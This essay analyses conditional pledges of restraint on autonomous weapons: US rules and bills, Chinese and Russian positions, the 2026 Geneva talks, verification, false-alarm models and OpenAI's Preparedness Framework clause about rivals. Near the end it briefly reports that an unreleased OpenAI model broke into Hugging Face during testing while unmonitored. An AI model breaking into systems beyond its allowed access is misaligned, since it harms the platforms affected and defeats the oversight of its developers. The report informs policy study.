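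Finally, historians notice restraints that fail or nearly fail, and seldom write about the others. Governments agreed in St Petersburg in 1868 not to use explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams, and this agreement, too, lapsed if an outside state joined a war. Armies have since ignored the exact weight limit but, as Scharre and Lamberth point out, they have not commonly used bullets meant to explode inside a person. Few people would think of this as a conditional pledge that worked. Ten failures in fourteen cases are therefore weak evidence of how often such pledges fail. But governments may have had nothing to gain by breaking some of the pledges that held, and counting those as successes would make such pledges look more effective than they are.

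## What states have promised about military AI, and on what conditions

No major military power appears to have promised to hold back from autonomous weapons only as long as its rivals do. These weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have issued internal rules with waivers, proposed a very narrow ban, or refused any new limit. None of these stated positions depends on rivals' restraint the way Germany's 1939 note on gas did, although some governments may be applying a similar condition without writing it down.

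### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that anyone who commands or operates a weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic objects that neither version makes clear what level is appropriate.

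The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, in both its 2012 and 2023 versions, mostly sets out who must approve them. People often mistake it for a ban on weapons that fire without human approval, but the 2012 version did not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Three senior officials must approve certain weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces field them. Non-lethal systems and those that defend bases and ships are exempt from this review, according to War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive it "in cases of urgent military need", which Human Rights Watch (2023) calls a significant loophole. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said the directive had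 not yet required any weapon to go through the review.

The waiver could work as an unwritten reciprocity clause, since a rival's use of autonomous weapons would be an obvious reason to invoke it. But it exempts the Pentagon only from a review. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that the directive governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons, while separate guidance and the law of war make a human responsible for using them. A commander using a weapon approved under the waiver would still have to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

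The waiver also does not require any action by an enemy, let alone a violation. The deputy secretary could grant it because enemy jamming had cut the links to remotely piloted drones, and jamming breaks no rule. In this respect the waiver is looser than the clauses of 1939. In its note, Germany at least told Britain that it would not use gas if Britain did not. The American waiver offers China and Russia no such bargain, so it gives them no reason to hold back.

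### Bills before Congress

A defence secretary can rewrite a directive. In 2026 several members of Congress proposed putting limits on military AI into law, after the AI company Anthropic quarrelled with the Pentagon over the company's red lines on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

The proposal with the best prospects was part of the annual defence bill. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft for 2027 that would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The phrase comes from the directive, but the committee partly defined it. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, take manual control of it and stop it, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have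 to log failures and near misses. None of these duties would lapse because of a rival's actions. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and it gave the job of checking the weapons to a testing office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

The *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill proposed by Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, would ban the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". The defence secretary could waive the ban for a particular system for up to a year, and renew the waiver, after certifying in writing that "extraordinary circumstances affecting the national security of the United States" required it. The secretary would also have to certify that the system was no more likely than trained human operators to produce a result its commander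 did not intend. Congress would have to receive notice within five days.

Like Slotkin's waiver, the British rules on reprisals leave the decision to the highest level of government and do not allow the measures to continue indefinitely. But the British rules require a serious violation by the enemy, and the waiver does not. A defense secretary could treat a Chinese build-up or a shortage of American pilots as an extraordinary circumstance, and would not have to warn anyone abroad. The waiver would also permit more than the one in the current directive, which lets the Pentagon skip a review in an emergency. Slotkin's bill would let it use a weapon without the human judgment that the bill otherwise requires.

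US Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced a bill that would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous weapon, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*. For the first five years, commanders would also have to confirm AI-generated targets with a source that did not use AI. The bill exempts missile defence, where a person may be too slow to approve each shot.

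None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version of the defence bill in June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). On 22 October the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, was still urging Congress to add limits (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). Congress was still working on the bill at the start of December, and it was unclear whether the Senate committee's wording would survive.

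### Robert Work's refusal

American officials have sometimes spoken more frankly about rivals than they have written in policy. In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, told a public audience, "We will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision." He made an exception for things that happen faster than people can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. The Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat* reports that he expected some other countries to be less cautious. He thought "authoritarian regimes" might like autonomous weapons because they would let a handful of leaders control more of the fighting.

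At the same event, Work said that the United States might face a competitor more willing to delegate authority to machines, and would then have to decide how best to compete. Together, his remarks were close to a conditional pledge, because he promised restraint and hinted at what might end it. But the condition he hinted at was a rival's willingness to delegate, which he could only guess at. He also did not say how much delegation would be too much, or how the United States would respond. His promise went further than the directive then in force, which did not rule out weapons that select and attack targets by themselves.

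### The Autonomous Warfare Command

By 2026 the Pentagon was reorganising to use drones and robots in large numbers. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which would combine buying such weapons with using them. Xinhua, China's state news agency, also reported in *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) that the Pentagon had asked for 74 billion dollars for drones and defences against them.

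*U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth presented the command as a response to recent advances in drones and AI targeting, and drew his main lesson from Ukraine. In this account of the speech, he did not use China to justify the command. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* does cite China. It justifies higher military spending, including on drones, by "the threat posed by increasingly aligned adversaries", and lists China first. But the committee was defending the whole defence budget, and did not accuse China of breaking any restraint on autonomous weapons.

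The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set targets of 7 January for choosing the commander and 1 October 2027 for starting operations. A new command of this kind needs a law, but the memo added that if Congress did not pass one, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The Senate committee that wanted rules on human judgment also proposed a command for robotics and autonomous systems in the same draft bill.

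Many of the drones such a command buys will probably have human pilots, so creating the command does not break a promise about human judgment. A rival might still be alarmed, because the same drones, factories and trained crews would be useful to a country whether or not it meant to keep people in control.

### China and Russia

In April 2018, China's delegation in Geneva said it wanted a treaty to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development.

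China also defined these weapons very narrowly in a paper submitted that month. To count, a weapon would have to be lethal, operate without human control throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, attack indiscriminately, and learn to do things people had not expected. Few commanders would want such a weapon. In 2022 China called weapons with these features "unacceptable" and treated weapons that remained under human control as acceptable, even if they were highly autonomous. By this standard, a drone that picked its own targets might be acceptable as long as someone could call it back.

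China would therefore give up little under its own proposal, as it did with its 1964 nuclear pledge. A ban on use alone would also let China make and store autonomous weapons, as the Geneva Protocol let states do with gas. China does not appear to have promised not to use these weapons before a treaty exists. Its position is loosely reciprocal, in that it would accept a limit along with other states.

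Russia has offered less. It argues that the existing law of war covers autonomous weapons, according to the legal news site Jurist. In a 2024 paper, it said the talks in Geneva must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia has not said what another state could do to make it accept new rules, so its position is not a conditional offer.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

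The clearest joint commitment between rivals concerns nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and, in the White House's words, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Neither made his country's commitment conditional on the other's, and they set no terms for ending it. They also did not define human control or agree on how to verify it.

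Neither government is known to have withdrawn the statement, so it appears to stand. But it was never a treaty, and Biden left office two months later. The Senate's draft defence bill would give the American part legal force by forbidding the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Slotkin's bill contains a similar ban, which her one-year waiver does not cover. The Senate committee left out a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well, so a president could still choose among targets suggested by AI.

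Both leaders could accept the statement fairly easily because neither had much to gain from letting a machine decide. A government that expected a surprise attack to kill its leaders might see more advantage in automation. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on a launch order if its leaders were dead, though the process still involved duty officers. Russia was not a party to the Lima statement.

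### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

Experts from the member states had spent three years discussing what such a treaty might contain. In their working draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), they provisionally agreed to describe an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. They adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as their chair later told a United Nations committee. The same day, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that the two countries might prevent an agreement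 on rules.

Most governments wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty immediately. In October, fifty of them, including France, Germany, Italy and Brazil, proposed that experts negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting. By the middle of the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one.

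The Straits Times reported in *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The United States preferred voluntary norms and wanted each state to apply its own controls under existing law. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and kept raising objections until the last day.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the drafts through the final night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he is not neutral, but he gives the wording at each stage. At about two in the morning on Saturday, the text still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegates reportedly had no instructions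 from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. The session ended just before five, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. They will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. Campaigners called this a "watered-down mandate", while the UN's head of disarmament, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

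Earlier mandates partly support both sides. In 2021 the same states told their experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The experts now have to write the instrument itself, which is progress. But states have taken five years to get from possible measures to a text that may not be binding, and any member can still block it.

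Like the old general participation clause, the consensus rule makes a limit depend on every state. The resemblance is only partial, because new protocols to the convention bind only the states that join them. Russia and the United States could therefore have let the others write a treaty and stayed out. They probably resisted because a treaty would have put pressure on them anyway. Once most states have declared a weapon unlawful, a government that uses it faces more pressure to justify itself, as Italy did when it used gas in 1935.

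### How much reciprocity there is

| Position | Operative words | Ways out | Link to a rival's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Waiver of the senior review for "urgent military need"; the Pentagon can rewrite the directive | Not stated, but a rival's use could count as a need |
| Slotkin's bill (not law) | "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision" | One-year waiver for "extraordinary circumstances" | Not stated, but a rival's use could count |
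| Senate committee's draft defence bill (not law) | "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" | None tied to an enemy's breach | None |
| Work's refusal, 2016 | "We will not delegate lethal authority to a machine" | Cyber and electronic warfare | Hinted at in the same speech |
| US–China statement, 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | None stated | None, though both made it together |
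| China's proposed ban, since 2018 | No use of fully autonomous lethal weapons; development allowed | Narrow definition | Depends on a treaty with others |
| Russia | Existing law is enough | No new promise to escape | None stated |
| Geneva mandate, 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Any member can block the result | Depends on every member's agreement |

These positions almost never make restraint explicitly conditional on what other states do. The condition may be unwritten, but there is only limited evidence for that. If American restraint depended on China's, we would expect officials to threaten to relax it if China delegated more to machines, and to offer to keep it if China did not. Robert Work came close to making the threat, but nobody seems to have made the offer.

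The refusals in Geneva do not seem to have depended much on reciprocity either. A government that feared only being bound before its rivals should have welcomed a treaty covering all of them, but the United States and Russia both opposed one. They could reasonably answer that nobody knows how to tell whether a rival is complying, so the honest side would in practice be bound alone. But they may also want the weapons. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News says that both countries want more freedom to develop them, and when Hegseth cited Ukraine, his argument was about what works in battle. In most of the older cases, too, the expected gain mattered more than the wording of the pledge.

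So states seem to treat a rival's expected behaviour mainly as a reason to build autonomous weapons, and much less as a condition for holding back. This could be more dangerous than a written condition, because an American officer has no evidence of an actual event to check when the reason is a prediction about what China will do in ten years. To invoke its 1939 note on gas, Germany needed at least a report that an enemy had used gas, and its officers could examine the report and reject it, as they did in Russia in 1941.

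A simple promise not to use autonomous weapons first would have a different problem, because someone may already have used them. Armies have used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to The Straits Times, and activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few places. A state could therefore claim release from the promise soon after making it, as Germany could have done with its 1916 submarine pledge.

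### The argument over keeping a free hand

Horowitz defends the American approach partly because autonomy in weapons is old and, in his view, mostly beneficial. Since the early 1980s, about forty armed forces have used autonomous systems, including ships' guns that can shoot down missiles by themselves when too many arrive at once. Some missiles search for a radar after launch and destroy it without further instructions. Horowitz thinks such weapons kill fewer civilians than Second World War bombing did, and that a loosely worded ban could cover them by accident.

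He also points to jamming. In Ukraine, Russian jammers often cut the link between a drone and its pilot in the last stretch before the target, and some Ukrainian drones can now finish the attack alone. This makes any reciprocal promise difficult, because an army that gave up this kind of autonomy would go on losing drones to jamming even if its enemy made and kept the same promise. An army that gave up gas, by contrast, lost little if its enemy gave it up too.

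Horowitz trusts commanders to be careful because their own lives depend on reliable weapons, and he stresses that the law already makes a human accountable for every use of force. Schneider objected that legal limits mean little if a defence secretary ignores them. Horowitz replied that this would be a reason for a company not to deal with the Pentagon at all, and is not specific to autonomous weapons. That reply may help a company choose its customers, but it doesn't help China, which has to plan for what the Pentagon might do even if it distrusts the Pentagon.

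Critics of this discretion can argue from the same uncertainty. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic complains that the American waivers lack transparency. A Chinese planner who read the directive could not tell how much human judgment the United States considers appropriate, or whether anyone had waived the review. A cautious planner would assume the worst and prepare for it, and American officials could then cite those preparations.

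Many campaigners also want rules before the weapons become too common to regulate easily. Price's history of the stigma against gas gives some support to this view. He traces the stigma to the early ban of 1899, although that ban did not prevent gas warfare in 1915.

A firm promise can also help people inside a government who want to hold back, as Roosevelt's pledge on gas helped Admiral Leahy in 1945. An American officer who objected to an autonomous weapon today could cite a phrase that the Pentagon has never clearly defined and a review that it can waive. The officer could also cite a law if Congress passed the Senate committee's text.

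Most of Horowitz's examples concern missiles, radars and tanks. These are good reasons not to ban every weapon that chooses its own target, but weaker reasons for letting a machine choose which people to kill. According to Jurist, Stop Killer Robots objected to the Geneva mandate because it delays a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people. A state that accepted that ban could still keep its missile defences and use drones that finish an attack on a tank after losing their signal.

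## Detecting a broken AI pledge and drafting one that survives mistakes

A government could offer its rivals a bargain on autonomous weapons by copying the form of the older promises: "We will not let weapons attack people without human approval unless an adversary does so first." Deciding whether an adversary had done so could take months, because the evidence would be mostly wreckage, radio recordings and rumour.

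### What an outsider could observe

Soldiers under a drone attack can see the aircraft and what it hits, but not whether a person or software chose the target. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a weapon's sensors may be visible from outside while its algorithm is not, so a "smart" weapon can look much like a "dumb" one. Poison gas attacks, by contrast, left burns and shell casings that a doctor or chemist could examine.

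An engineer can change a drone's software overnight so that it no longer needs a pilot's approval to attack. Jamming can have a similar effect mid-flight. Suppose a pilot is steering by video when an enemy jammer cuts the link, and the software carries on alone. If the pilot had already picked out a soldier, most people would say a human approved the attack. If not, the software chose the victim after the enemy's own jamming removed the human. Only the pilot's side knows whether the pilot had chosen the target before losing the link.

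Two governments could also agree on every fact about an attack and still disagree about whether it broke the pledge. "Approval" might mean choosing one man on a screen, or launching a drone towards a village with orders to hit whatever it finds there. China's proposed definition might allow even the drone launch.

### Reports from Ukraine

The best-documented case is a Russian attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises an investigation by The New York Times, which relied on Ukrainian drone experts, officials and forensic investigators. They found that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. About six flew together, and none sent radio signals. They carried small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The computer in the drone that killed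 the three people was unencrypted, so the investigators could read its code, which they said showed the kinds of targets it had learned to recognise.

This is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drones at the end, but it does not settle whether Russia would have broken the sample pledge. The investigators think that an operator programmed each drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, where the drone picked its final target, such as a propane tank. If so, a person had approved an attack on the station. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) adds that the drone crashed into a wall on its way there and that the debris killed the three civilians, so Russia could argue that the weapon never attacked people.

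Ukraine also has an interest in the finding. Its officials showed reporters two other drones with the same computers, but the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the civilians. If Russia encrypts the next drone, investigators may have only the missing antenna as evidence.

Accounts of an earlier Russian drone, the V2U, differ on how much control a human has. Ukrainian military intelligence published details of it in June 2025, and Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) treated its abilities as unconfirmed. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons*, it can attack with no connection to an operator. But Calibre Defence noted that an operator can also steer it onto a target remotely, and that it was unclear what the software had been trained to attack.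 If both accounts are right, two V2Us could hit the same trench on the same day and only one would break the pledge, because an operator steered the other.

Ukraine may have gone further, and earlier. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, described a test near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. Ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets and attacked without human approval, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that two Russian soldiers died. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukraine bans fully autonomous final targeting of humans, though officials were discussing with defence companies whether to loosen the rule. If his account is true, the public learned of a clear breach only about two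 years later, because someone on the responsible side disclosed it.

False alarms are just as easy to imagine. In May 2026 a Russian blogger warned that Ukrainian drones were steering themselves towards faces and body heat. According to a reposted article, *Russia Claims Ukraine Is Using AI Drones That Lock onto Faces*, a Ukrainian open-source analysis channel looked at footage of the alleged strike and suggested that an ordinary drone had fired a directional charge from about ten metres away. The sourcing is poor, but a government at war would receive many reports that were no more reliable.

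Specialists also disagree more generally about whether fully autonomous weapons exist yet. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts said that no weapon yet combined navigation, detection, selection and attack without a pilot. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* likewise found that AI was taking over some functions, such as recognising targets, but not the whole process. Some of this disagreement is about dates and definitions. But Gerald Mako, who wrote the first of the two Small Wars Journal articles, warns that states may start adapting to autonomous weapons before anyone has proved that an enemy uses them.

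### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose two states make the sample pledge and both keep it. Each month, each side has an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the other has cheated, and a single false alarm ends the pledge. Both sides must avoid an error every month, so the pledge has a probability of 0.98^24, or about 62 per cent, of surviving one year and 0.98^72, or about 23 per cent, of surviving three. On average, it lasts about 25 months, even though neither side cheats.

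If a side may end the pledge only after alarms in two successive months, the pledge's chance of surviving three years rises to about 97 per cent. If the victim is certain to notice cheating, this rule gives a real cheat one extra month. If the victim has only a 50 per cent chance of noticing in any month, the average wait before it may end the pledge rises from two months to six.

| What ends the pledge | Survives one year | Survives three years | Average wait to act on real cheating, if noticed half the time |
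|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 62% | 23% | 2 months |
| Alarms in two successive months | 99% | 97% | 6 months |
| The same, if a false alarm has a 50% chance of recurring the next month | 80% | 50% | 6 months |
| Any two alarms within six months | 97% | 89% | 4 months |

The third row drops the assumption that one month's error is independent of the last. An analyst who misreads a new type of drone in March will probably misread it in April too. A second alarm is therefore much more informative if it comes from different evidence examined by different people.

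Adding countries also makes the pledge likely to fail sooner. With three countries, each watching the other two, there are six chances of error every month instead of two. Under the one-alarm rule, the pledge's chance of lasting a year falls to 23 per cent.

Nobody has measured the real rate of false alarms, and it would probably rise in a crisis. The model also leaves out deliberate cheating by either side and assumes that a government must act on every alarm. A government with little to gain from autonomous attacks might decline to act on doubtful reports, as German headquarters did when it received reports of gas in 1941. A government that wanted to make such attacks could do so without waiting for a false alarm.

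### Retaliation under error

Game theorists have studied a similar problem in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gains by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. A player using a well-known strategy, tit for tat, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

Per Molander showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (1985) that tit for tat copes badly with mistakes. One accidental act of cheating starts a feud in which the players take turns retaliating until another mistake ends or changes the pattern. Over a long enough game, two such players do no better than if they chose each move by tossing a coin, however rare the mistakes are. The sample pledge is harsher than tit for tat because it never returns to cooperation after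 an alarm.

Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod compared ways to handle mistakes in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995). A generous player lets some of the other's cheating go unpunished. A contrite player who has cheated by accident does not retaliate when punished for it. Both approaches worked well, and contrition did better against players who had adapted to mistakes.

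The players in these games made mistakes only in what they did, but governments under the sample pledge can also be mistaken in what they believe. If a drone's software attacks a soldier by accident, its government can admit the fault and accept a limited response. If the other side has merely misread some wreckage, the accused government has nothing to admit and will see any retaliation as the first breach. Contrition can't help in that case, so the injured side would have to be generous or ask before acting. The games are also simpler than war because everyone knows the payoffs and no single round can destroy a player.

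### Drafting for mistakes

A better clause would have a narrower trigger. It could require repeated attacks on people that the adversary's government had ordered or tolerated, and in which no person had approved the target. A single malfunction or disobedient unit would then not release anyone from the pledge. The clause should also name the allies it covers. A narrow trigger does leave room for evasion, since an army could aim its drones at occupied vehicles and say that it was attacking only the vehicles. The Zaporizhzhia strike might not meet the trigger, which the victims' families would reasonably find outrageous.

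A pledge should lapse when a rival uses an autonomous weapon rather than when it acquires one. Any army with camera drones and cheap computers could probably build such a weapon, so a pledge conditioned on possession might lapse immediately. But a pledge that limits only use lets both sides keep these weapons ready.

The clause could require evidence in the form of wreckage from at least two attacks, examined by experts from a country outside the war. It could also exclude old incidents, so that a report of a single test two years earlier would not justify retaliation now. However, neutral experts might never reach the front line, and autonomous weapons may leave little evidence because there may be no operator logs or video.

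Before retaliating, the accuser should put its case to the adversary, through a third country if necessary, and wait, say for thirty days. The accused might explain the incident, punish somebody or release its own records. It would at least know about the accusation, so the retaliation would not look like an unprovoked attack. The wait also gives investigators time. Identifying the gas at Bari took almost a week, and examining damaged software could take longer.

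The most useful change may be to have the pledge resume automatically. If one alarm suspended it for two months instead of ending it, the pledge would be in force about 93 per cent of the time in the long run, with the same 2 per cent error rate and even without the two-alarm rule. This assumes that the other side does not escalate during the suspension, which is a strong assumption because the attacks in those two months would be real even if the alarm was false. Limiting the response to the same kind of weapon and to the forces responsible would make escalation a little less likely.

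A government could also give the whole pledge a fixed term, such as five years. If its needs changed, it could let the pledge expire without inventing a breach.

With these changes, the pledge might read:

> We will not use weapons to attack people unless a person has approved the target. If an adversary's government repeatedly orders or tolerates attacks without such approval on us or our listed allies, we will publish physical evidence that neutral experts have examined, and wait thirty days for an answer. We may then use weapons without such approval for up to sixty days, but only against the forces responsible. We will need new evidence to do so again. This pledge lasts five years.

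This pledge is much harder to remember than "no gas", and simple limits have tended to last longer. Its first sentence is still fairly simple, and most of the complication is in the rules for leaving. The pledge also needs to define "approved the target". A government could require that a person had seen the particular target shortly before the attack, but it would have to set a time limit.

### Whether forgiveness invites cheating

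A rival can plan around such a clause. Under the two-month rule, it could use autonomous weapons in January, stop in February and start again in March without causing alarms in successive months. It could also blame each attack on a malfunction and keep fighting during every consultation period. A government that keeps the pledge would lose soldiers to weapons it had pledged not to use. This objection is serious because an offensive can succeed or fail within thirty days.

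Treating any two alarms within six months as a breach solves part of the problem. A rival that cheats every other month can no longer evade the rule, and the pledge still has an 89 per cent chance of lasting three years without being ended by false alarms. The injured side can also defend itself while it waits, because the pledge still allows it to jam the drones, shoot them down or bomb their launch sites.

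Molander's work suggests how often a victim can forgive cheating without rewarding it. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side in each round, mutual cheating 1, successful cheating 5, and being cheated 0. A rival that cheats once gains 2 more than it would from restraint. If the victim retaliates in the next round and the rival accepts it, the rival loses 3. If the victim retaliates with probability *q*, the rival's average loss is 3*q*, which cancels the gain when *q* is at least two-thirds. The victim can therefore forgive up to a third of the offences. But if successful cheating were worth 6, even certain retaliation of this kind would only cancel the gain, so any forgiveness would reward cheating.

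So the reply depends on how much a rival could gain before anyone responded. For small drones, the gain from a month of cheating may be modest, since an army can already kill soldiers with piloted drones. But jamming makes autonomy more valuable, and large swarms might make it decisive. A state that feared losing a war within the waiting period should not sign this clause, and probably would not keep to it if it signed.

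### Verification and incident agreements

Better verification would reduce both false alarms and undetected cheating. Lamberth and Scharre describe four approaches, but each has problems when applied to this pledge. Inspectors could examine a weapon's software, but its owner could change the software after they left. Devices that continuously monitored the code could report such changes, if engineers can make them work. But these devices could also cause false alarms, because a routine update on the eve of a conflict might look like preparation to cheat. Engineers could instead build the permitted code into hardware that nobody can easily alter, but armies would dislike this if they needed to update their drones every few weeks to counter new jamming.

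States could also regulate something easier to see, for example by banning all small armed drones, whether or not a pilot controls them. Some Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. A ban would be the easiest rule to check, but Russia and Ukraine depend on these drones and would be unlikely to accept it. Rules about behaviour are more modest. They could, for example, keep armed drones away from certain areas, and an observer can see whether a drone enters an area without knowing whether a pilot controls it.

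Controls on computer chips look least promising here. They may restrict the training of the largest AI models, which takes thousands of specialised chips, but running a finished model takes far fewer. Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that Nvidia's small computer is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets.

Lamberth and Scharre also propose an agreement on incidents involving autonomous vessels, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Under that agreement, the American and Soviet navies accepted rules for ships and aircraft operating near each other and met every year to review what had gone wrong. A modern version could specify how an uncrewed ship should behave near other ships and how an armed one should signal before using force. It would not show whether a human had approved an attack, but it would give officers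 a regular channel for asking about a strange incident and some practice in trusting the answer. This would help most between countries at peace, such as the United States and China, and very little between Russia and Ukraine.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

A conditional clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains several of these safeguards. The framework sets out what protections a model needs before release if it reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. At the "Critical" level, protections must be in place even during development. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released such a system without comparable protections, it may lower its own requirements in that area.

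OpenAI may change its safeguards in this way only if it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim. These conditions set a standard of evidence, require public notice and limit the response. The German note on gas in 1939 did none of these. But OpenAI judges the evidence itself, and the clause does not require it to consult the rival first and does not say when the old safeguards would return.

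The trigger is also wider than OpenAI's shorter announcement suggests. The announcement mentions only a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, but the full text also covers one that develops such a system without releasing it. Outsiders usually cannot test another company's model until it is released. Under the framework, OpenAI's safety advisers are also supposed to consider the risk from other companies' models whenever they judge whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's carelessness could therefore affect their judgement without OpenAI invoking the clause or announcing anything.

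Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The argument for it is that if a dangerous ability is already freely available, strict safeguards on one more model may protect hardly anybody. But if several companies reasoned this way, each could find that its own change added little risk, even though the changes together added a great deal. The other companies would then only have to be more careful than the least careful one.

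The confirmation might also be hard because a company that can misjudge its own model could more easily misjudge a competitor's. In 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

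On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. By then it had paused some training and made closer monitoring compulsory for its most capable models, which takes about 20 per cent more computing. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical level, for cyberattacks, and still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. It is unclear whether the new version will keep the clause about rivals.
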